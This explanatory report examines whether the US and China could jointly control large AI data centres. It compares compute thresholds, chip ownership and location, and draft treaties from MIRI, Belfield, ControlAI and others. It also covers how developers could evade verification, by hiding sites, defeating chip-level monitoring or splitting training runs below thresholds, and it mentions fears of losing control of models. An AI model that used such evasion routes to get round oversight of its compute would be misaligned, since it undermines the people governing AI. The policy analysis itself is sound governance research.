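# International control over large data centres: how feasible is it under great-power rivalry?

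## What is international control over large data centres, and why start with computing power?

Under international control over large data centres, governments would jointly set rules for the sites where companies train and run frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and check that every party follows them. The rules could range from requiring reports on what a site contains to ordering it to shut down. So far, such control has only been proposed. Supporters want governments to be able to slow, steer or halt frontier AI because they fear its use in cyberattacks or biological weapons, and some also fear that people will lose control of the models. Agreement is difficult because the United States and China, whose consent matters most, are competing for the lead in this technology.

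### What a large data centre contains

Such a site holds racks of AI chips, processors specialised for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Fast cables link thousands of chips so that they can work on one job, which requires large amounts of electricity and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), an early case for governing AI through its hardware, gives the example of an Amazon system with 20,000 H100s. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the system's servers need more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

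Chips differ in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents. For example, 4,000 chips that are each two and a half times as fast as an H100 count as 10,000. A large data centre has roughly 10,000 or more H100-equivalents and draws about 10 megawatts or more, though proposals set different thresholds. The leading sites are far bigger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer as of March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts and held hardware worth some $7 billion. The power needs of leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every year. On that trend, the leading machine of June 2030 would hold 2 million AI chips and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Companies may not find that much power in one place and may instead spread a training run over several sites.

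These sites train AI models and run them. In training, the chips pass enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, to improve its output. Running the finished model, called inference, means computing an answer to an input. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. But millions of people use these models at once, and running them takes up most AI computing. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of 80 to 90% from Nvidia and Amazon. A ban on new training would therefore leave existing chatbots online, while closing the sites would take them offline too.

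### From FLOP to days and chips

Compute is short for computing power. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount above which they monitor, license or forbid a training run. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

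One formula connects a limit in FLOP with actual chips in an actual building:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and 40% of peak is a reasonable figure for a large run, so each H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That gives these training times:

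| Size of the training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 19 months | 58 days | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (Biden's order) | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

A compute threshold for training is in practice also a rule about big sites, because no developer would wait eight years to train a model at a small one. Biden's order covered both training runs and sites, and required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could reach the order's training threshold in about a month. These times are approximate because the share of peak speed achieved varies from run to run. Chips also perform more operations a second when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, so a careful rule has to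 specify the precision.

### Why advocates start with compute

A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute to build a model. Sastry and colleagues rated these inputs by how easily an authority can detect, withhold and count them, and by how few suppliers there are. Compute was the only input to score high on any measure, and it scored high on all four.

The reasons for starting with computing power are mostly physical. A large data centre needs land, permits, cooling and a lot of electricity, and satellites can usually detect it. However, an owner could still put one underground or inside another factory, and satellite images do not show what the chips are computing. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and capacity used by one customer is unavailable to others at the same time. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Few firms make them. Belfield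 points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under international supply controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Algorithms are ideas, and once published they can be copied at no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A finished model is nearly as hard to contain. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem, so even a government that had destroyed every copy could not prove it to a rival. This is why proponents of control prefer to act before training is complete. Enforcing rules on use alone would require finding every copy, including stolen ones, on hardware too modest to attract attention.

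These arguments would matter little if developers didn't need large numbers of chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* therefore puts necessity first among its arguments for focusing on compute, noting that the computing used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Belfield writes that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms or training across scattered sites made big data centres unnecessary.

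Some of that weakening has begun. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 per year according to the estimates Barnett collects. At the low end, a model that needs 10,000 H100s for a month today would need about 370 for a month in three years' time, far too few to count as a large data centre. At the high end, it would need fewer than 170 after a single year. This range is too wide for anyone to predict how long a given threshold would remain useful. Limiting compute also limits the experiments researchers use to find better algorithms, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps would slow such progress dramatically. Some proposals would therefore restrict certain research as well.

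Another problem is that models can now gain ability after training, by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing among them. This can use as much compute as a small training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a growing view in the literature that training thresholds work as a first filter but cannot be the whole regime. Barnett partly answers this by arguing that if dangerous amounts of such reasoning need a lot of compute, they will happen on large clusters that inspectors already watch. The case for starting with compute is that it is easier to control than anything else that goes into a model, though that advantage is shrinking.

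### Degrees of control

The mildest form of control is reporting, in which owners of data centres declare their chips and developers declare their large training runs. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Biden's order showed authorities can administer such a duty, although the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. But the American and European rules relied on figures that the companies supplied, with no independent technical means of checking them. That may be enough between allies, but it will not be enough between rivals.

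Inspection adds a way to check what owners declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides this into confirming that owners use compute as they claim and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. It covers only operations that involve thousands of AI chips for several months. By the formula above, 5,000 H100s working for 90 days perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little less than it took to train GPT-4. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection could begin with little preparation. Monitoring built into the chips or attached to them would probably remain possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in monitoring would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to be present in enough chips.

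Under licensing, a developer may not start a large training run until an authority approves it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a version in which companies that rent out computing power would confirm that a developer had registered before granting access. It judges this technologically feasible but does not assess whether it is politically feasible. Belfield would also deny chips to companies that refuse oversight, a penalty that needs no court.

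A cap forbids everyone from running training above a certain size, or from holding more than a certain number of chips outside monitored sites. One draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. Caps need stricter verification than reporting does. When a report is missed, the other parties lose some information, but a single secret run above a cap could give the cheater the advantage that the others gave up.

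Shutdown is the most extreme form of control, but it is easier to verify than limits on what running chips may do. Barnett describes it as a last resort for governments that do not trust chip monitoring. They power down or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Inspectors can check that a chip has no power more easily than they can check that it is doing only permitted work. However, a shutdown ends every service that ran on those chips and does nothing about chips and sites that a government never declared. Feasibility therefore does not fall evenly from reporting to shutdown. For a declared site, the technical problem is hardest in the middle of that range, where chips keep running under conditions, while the political difficulty keeps rising all the way to shutdown.

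### Three meanings of "feasible"

People who disagree about whether control is feasible are often answering different questions. One is the technical question of whether the parties could detect cheating by a determined state early enough to respond. Another is whether governments would accept the limits and the inspectors. A third is whether an agreement would last while algorithms improve, chips spread and alliances shift.

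The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for building verification into chips, to a standard good enough for use between states, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Experts disagree less about whether governments would accept such verification today. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be retreating from stricter proposals so as not to fall behind each other. Barnett, whose employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has proposed an international halt, concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification now. But he considers their refusal reversible, and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, governments could come to accept control after it has stopped being technically possible.

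These distinctions help with a recurring dispute about whether joint control over large data centres is achievable. One view is that it is almost unimaginable in the near term, because the two governments distrust each other, both treat AI as a source of national power, and neither would let the other's inspectors into its most sensitive sites. The opposing view is that only political will is missing, and that this can change quickly once leaders are frightened enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also from MIRI, come close to the second view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but say that the political will does not yet exist.

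Both camps can agree about the present state of politics. They disagree about how fast it could change, and about whether verification would work if leaders asked for it. Scher and colleagues assume it would, and propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips until the monitoring technology, which is still unfinished, exists. This answers part of the technical objection but makes the political one harder to answer, because the less the parties can trust the monitoring devices, the more foreign inspectors each of them has to admit.

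## What agreements have been proposed?

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades. Other proposals would let companies train much larger models first, or would supervise frontier AI without halting it.

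### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, initially as its only members. The council could act only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

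Scher and colleagues give the two governments this position because a halt by one would not last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused and nobody else did, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The two governments would therefore press other states to join, and only members could own large numbers of AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

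The rules on training depend on the size of the run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the compute it will use. American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, must each approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned, although the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

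In the middle band, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, so they couldn't try out new algorithms. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP. The weights of many of these models are public, so governments can't stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications.

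These limits are far below current practice. Training GPT-4 took twenty times as much compute as the ban allows, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times the limit. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP training run costs around a million dollars, which many companies and universities could afford.

To enforce the training rules, governments would have to know where the chips are. Each would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared data centre. Large sites could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found this kind of consolidation only in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Governments would also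 update their register of chips every 90 days, and nobody could move chips between sites without the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. If inspectors could not establish what the chips at a site were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. But every transfer of chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could buy the machines as a member, leave the agreement, and go on producing chips for years.

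Finally, governments would ban some research, including work on more efficient training, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they propose it because algorithms improve so quickly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven. Without a research ban, monitors would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters until even home computers became a concern. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would still be allowed. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers and track where they work. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues think that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

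Under the draft, the United States would give up its lead and let Chinese officials block any American training run above 10²² FLOP. China would have to give American officials the same power. China could normally buy AI chips from other members, which American export controls now restrict. But the research ban would stop Chinese chipmakers from catching up, and Washington could still block China's purchases of chip-making machines.

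Scher and colleagues concede most of this. The downsides they list are the loss of the American lead, useful AI that would go unbuilt, losses for industry and investors, the possible leak of secrets through inspections, and powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, and outline stages by which states could build up to the full treaty. They accept these downsides because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would think the treaty does a lot of harm for little benefit.

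### Why the limit is sixteen chips

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, together they manage 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The time they need to reach each threshold is:

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds, or five years

Scher and colleagues estimate that a run requiring approval would take about a week and a banned run about two years, because they assume lower-precision arithmetic and chips running at 50% of peak performance. On either calculation, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could secretly complete a run that requires approval, but would need years to complete a banned one.

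The ban on large training runs depends on this second limit. If governments left clusters of 1,000 H100s unmonitored, an owner could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. With 160 chips it would take six months. Ten clusters of 16 chips would also take six months if their owners could link them over the internet without losing speed, which is one reason for banning research on distributed training.

Better algorithms would also shrink the margin. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10²² after three years, and sixteen H100s could train it in 67 days. The draft therefore needs the research ban to keep the chip limit useful. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

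Such a low limit is hard to enforce because inspectors have to look for something the size of a cupboard. MIRI admits that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of sixteen H100s reliably, but hopes they might notice a training run that lasts two years.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, so monthly inspections would be far too late. The draft provides for continuous checks at large declared sites.

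### Higher ceilings

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button", with much of the enforcement built into the hardware. One method is to give each chip an allowance of operations, after which it stops or slows down until an authority renews its licence. Export controls, production quotas and a global register of chips would back this up. The paper says that regulatory proposals often use 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold for closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, and Barten later gave that figure as the level above which the plan would ban training.

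Two other plans, *A Narrow Path* (2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), would set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Miotti had already proposed a worldwide limit on the compute used to develop advanced AI in a shorter paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). *Keep the Future Human*, an essay whose current text dates from March 2025, has a broader limit that covers all the compute behind a model's output, including what it uses while running. It would also cap an AI system's speed at 10²⁰ operations a second, the peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

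| Proposal | Ban above | Other duties above | Largest permitted run, compared with GPT-4 | Time to reach the ban on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP: approval and monitoring | One twentieth | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate level | Half | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP: licence | 50 times | 289 days |
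| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, including use | 10²⁵ FLOP: reporting | 50 times | 289 days |

The limits given here for Miotti and colleagues' plan come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who also list a ban on processing speeds above 10¹⁹ operations a second. If that ban applies to a single cluster, the plan is much stricter than its limit in FLOP suggests. A cluster running at that speed, equivalent to 10,000 H100s, would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. In one year it could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly six times the amount used to train GPT-4.

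Aguirre's ceiling is far easier to accept at first, because no model had used 10²⁷ FLOP when he proposed it and companies could have kept building larger models for some time. He admits that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious social disruption unless governments set it quite low. He would address those systems with safety rules and by making developers liable, even without fault, for harm done by their most autonomous and capable models.

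Aguirre asks the United States and China each to conclude, for its own reasons, that it does not want superintelligence, and then to sign an agreement that assures each of them about the other. Enforcement would rely on the few companies that design and make AI chips. China would therefore depend on limits that foreign companies build into hardware, though Aguirre suggests that a chip could require permission from several governments. Al Ramiah and colleagues would publish the design of their control hardware so that every country could check it. Both governments would have to accept an outside authority's power to withhold licences from their developers. *A Narrow Path* would go further and bring all frontier development under one international body. Aguirre supports that plan too, but expects it to need even more political will than his own.

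These authors concede that their proposals have drawbacks, some of them technical. Al Ramiah and colleagues say the most secure version of their hardware needs several years of research. A version based on existing chips could be ready within a year, but a well-funded attacker might get around it. They also do not assume that the political will exists. Aguirre expects protests about privacy and surveillance, and acknowledges that his system would give governments so much say over computing that it would closely resemble nationalisation.

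According to Koopmanschap and Barten, neither Aguirre nor Al Ramiah and colleagues propose any way to find hidden data centres. This is less serious for Aguirre's proposal, because exceeding his limit would take 100,000 H100s running for most of a year, and a site that large is hard to hide. Exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time would take only 1,000 H100s. A high limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it also allows models that Scher and colleagues consider too dangerous to build.

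### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement rather than a halt. The agency would check that each member country regulates its frontier developers properly, and the agreement would let only countries that pass this check import the most advanced AI chips. His models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons and keep access to civilian nuclear technology.

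National rules would come first, requiring developers to tell their government about a frontier training run before starting it. Developers might later need its approval, as they would for a rocket launch. Governments would also audit data centres, test models before release and require better protection against theft. Belfield cites a five-level RAND security scale on which no AI company had yet reached level three, the level needed to keep out organised cybercriminals.

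The international agency would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models in the United States and allied countries. These institutes would begin by testing frontier models together and agreeing on standards. Trial inspections of data centres would come last. The chip agreement would start by giving each chip a unique identity number and keeping a register of owners, and random audits would follow. The agency would monitor its members, promote research and help members share the benefits of AI.

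Belfield sets the threshold for extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ FLOP and expects it to rise, so that it continues to cover only the few largest models. He thinks a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, could be possible by 2030. Such a run would cost so much that governments would have to supervise only five to ten companies. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would keep their threshold low or reduce it, because they want to stop models from becoming more capable. A rising threshold keeps the burden on industry small, but as algorithms improve, it also exempts increasingly capable models from scrutiny.

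Washington could accept much of this plan without giving up its lead. It would have to regulate American companies more strictly and let an outside agency check the results, but it could do the most advanced training itself, through a partnership with allied governments and companies, which Belfield also proposes. China would be asked to submit its regulation to an agency built by the United States and its allies, in return for chips that Washington now withholds. The partnership plan has five phases, and agreements with adversaries come last. This order makes the plan easier to start, but it leaves the hardest negotiation until the institutions exist and China has had little part in designing them.

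Belfield concedes that building these institutions may take years or decades. The nuclear system took decades, and he considers gradual progress a strength because each step is modest. MIRI imagines its treaty entering into force one or two years after being proposed. If superintelligence is only a few years away, as MIRI fears, Belfield's inspections would probably begin after it had been built, but if it is much further off, his approach avoids most of the drawbacks of a halt.

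### Objections to FLOP thresholds

The compute used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. MIRI agrees that a limit on dangerous abilities would be better, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. They also considered measures such as the speed of memory and of connections between chips, but found them too complicated and variable to use as triggers for a pause.

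Choosing the compute limit is harder. Companies use scaling laws, formulas that relate training compute to a model's prediction errors, to forecast how their next model will perform. MIRI explains that these formulas can't identify a safe limit because a lower error rate does not translate directly into real-world abilities, and because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore calls its own thresholds a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty starts, and that any secret research after that would not make 10²² FLOP enough.

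MIRI argues for caution because it is uncertain where the danger begins. That is a good reason to set the limit well below the danger, but it would support a limit of 10²³ FLOP just as well as the one MIRI proposes. MIRI also has more practical aims, which are to preserve as much useful AI as possible and to avoid accidentally restricting hobbyists.

One reader of MIRI's explanation suggested that superintelligence might be possible with only 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. He argued that no government could police computing on that scale, so a plan should not depend on doing so. In that case, the thresholds would be useless, and only the ban on research would offer any protection.

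Another reader pointed out that regulators have set much higher thresholds, at 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in SB 53, California's law on frontier models. A ban at 10²⁴ would therefore cover models that current law does not treat as especially risky. MIRI replied that it had focused on safety and hoped its reasoning would also be useful to regulators. This is a fair defence of the number, but it does not make governments more likely to adopt it.

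The proposals also differ in how they would respond to better algorithms. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. This would keep the limit relevant, but each reduction would bring smaller sites under the rules, so inspectors would have more sites to find. Scher and colleagues would use the research ban to try to stop algorithms from improving. Aguirre notes that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed that trend, he writes, a compute limit would not be useful for very long, and governments would need rules based on risk or ability.

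Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that developers could also stay under a threshold by splitting a large training run into many small ones, each below the limit of the chips involved. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the compute used at different sites. Improving a model after its main training, or giving it more time to reason, raises a similar problem. Scher and colleagues address later improvements with their limit of 10²³ FLOP on existing models, and Aguirre counts the compute used for both.

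Scher and colleagues would place few restrictions on running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance AI research substantially by themselves. They say that once models can automate much of that research, governments will have to control what the models do as well as how they are trained, which requires more invasive monitoring. Models have become considerably more capable since then, but the 2026 conference version of the proposal keeps the same training thresholds.

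## Who would have to agree, and what would each give up?

The United States and China would have to agree first, because most of the world's AI chips are in one of the two countries or belong to their companies. But a chip's owner, user and location can fall under three different governments. For example, an American company can own chips in Malaysia that a Chinese developer rents. A treaty would have to settle which of the three governments is responsible for a chip, and the choice affects how much each country gives up.

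### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public estimates of who owns the world's AI compute come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch, a research group, bases them on company accounts, analysts' reports and its own work on data centres. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the beginning of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

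The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A licence for large training runs would therefore bind the developer, while a cap on chips would bind the company that rents them out.

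### Where the chips are

China's share is larger when compute is counted by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the American think tank Carnegie, puts the 2025 shares at about 75% for the United States, about 14% for China and less than 5% for the European Union. The Carnegie figures count large clusters, so comparing them with Epoch AI's doesn't show that China's share fell.

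The five largest data centres that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States. The table compares them with one site in Malaysia and one in China, using figures from Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* and *Huawei Horinger*.

| Data centre | Host country | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
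| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | United States | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | United States | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | Unknown | 584,000 | 473 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | China | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

These are estimates based largely on satellite images and permits. Epoch AI thinks its list covers about 45% of the world's AI compute, but the share could be anywhere from 30% to 78%.

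The Malaysian site holds seven times as much compute as Huawei's, but a treaty could not assign it to either side until someone established who owns and uses it. Chinese companies do use chips in Malaysia. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a plan by TikTok's Chinese parent company to use the chips through the cloud provider Aolani. A B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 36,000 would equal about 90,000 H100s, more than Horinger has. If a treaty counted only chips on Chinese soil, Beijing would not have to declare any of them.

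Europe has little compute by comparison. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less than New Carlisle. The Gulf matters mostly for the data centres it plans to build. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, lists announced sites of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia.

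### How much compute China has and can make

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese developers can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 14% of the world total. The newsletter added up four sources:

| Source of the chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
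| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |

The total could be as low as 1.8 million or as high as 4.8 million. Most of the doubt concerns rented and smuggled chips, which Epoch's 5% ownership figure leaves out. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Official Chinese figures don't resolve the uncertainty. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a national total of 788 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in June 2025, equal to nearly 800,000 H100s. A government speech, cited by a reader of the ChinaTalk article, gave twice that total for the end of the year. Capacity is unlikely to have doubled in six months, so the two figures may cover different things.

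China's own production of AI chips is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer, to make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of the compute it expects Nvidia to ship, with an upper estimate of 6%. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and if it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, but by Epoch's figures it would take Huawei to nearly four times Nvidia's 2026 output.

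Electricity is less of a constraint for China, which generates nearly two and a half times as much as the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the country has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Computing capacity at Horinger grew from 19,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents between June 2025 and August 2026, and Epoch projects that it will reach 141,000 by early 2028.

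Chinese chips also need more electricity for the same work, so a treaty that limited power rather than computing capacity would favour the United States. At 100 megawatts, a site as efficient as Colossus 2 could run about 118,000 H100-equivalents, while one like Horinger could run only 48,000. Negotiators might still prefer a power limit because it is easier to check from outside.

### What a freeze would cost each side

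A freeze at today's levels would preserve the American lead, whereas a low cap would remove much of it. Colossus 2 and Horinger show the difference:

| Rule | Colossus 2 (H100-equivalents) | Horinger (H100-equivalents) | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current size | 1,475,000 | 81,000 | 18 to 1 |
| At most 100,000 at any site | 100,000 | 81,000, rising to 100,000 | 1.2 to 1, then none |

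At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 can do about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days and Horinger 2.5 × 10²⁶. A freeze would make that gap permanent and cancel Horinger's expansion. Under the cap, SpaceXAI would have to switch off 93% of its chips, while Huawei could keep all of its own and add 19,000. American companies could still own many more sites with 100,000 chips each, so Beijing would probably want a limit on national totals as well.

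Even under a freeze, the United States would give up the planned growth of its data centres and the chance of a larger lead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, nearly twice the current capacity of Colossus 2.

If Epoch is right that Huawei will fall further behind by 2028, China would do better to accept a freeze now than in two years, and the United States would do better to wait. But China may not believe the forecast. It has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, and a freeze would mean stopping before that investment has paid off.

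MIRI's draft treaty would distribute the losses differently. Its ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would make the American advantage in training almost worthless, since Colossus 2 could reach the limit in 28 minutes and Horinger in under nine hours. But the draft puts few restrictions on running existing models, so the United States would still have about seven times as much compute as China for serving customers.

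### Countries that host data centres or hope to

Several governments' economic plans depend partly on AI data centres. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. India offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, and companies have announced sites there of up to 3 gigawatts. France has announced €109 billion of investment in AI and has a separate data-centre venture with the Emirates worth over $30 billion.

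Malaysia has already attracted large sites. Fortune (2025) traces the boom in Johor, the state next to Singapore, partly to Singapore's 2019 moratorium on new data centres. Developers crossed the border for cheap land and abundant energy, and the Malaysian government welcomed them as a way to develop its digital economy.

Such countries could see a deal between Washington and Beijing as a cartel. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Over 150 countries have none. If two governments with four-fifths of the world's AI compute froze capacity, they would keep what they had built and tell latecomers to stop building. Under MIRI's draft, other countries would have to join to own many chips, but the two founders would initially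 make the decisions.

A cartel normally restricts supply to raise its profits, whereas this agreement would also restrict its founders and would aim to prevent a catastrophe. That might not persuade the Emirates, which would lose its planned data centre whatever the motive. The country might accept limits more readily if it got guaranteed access to computing power or a vote on how the limits change.

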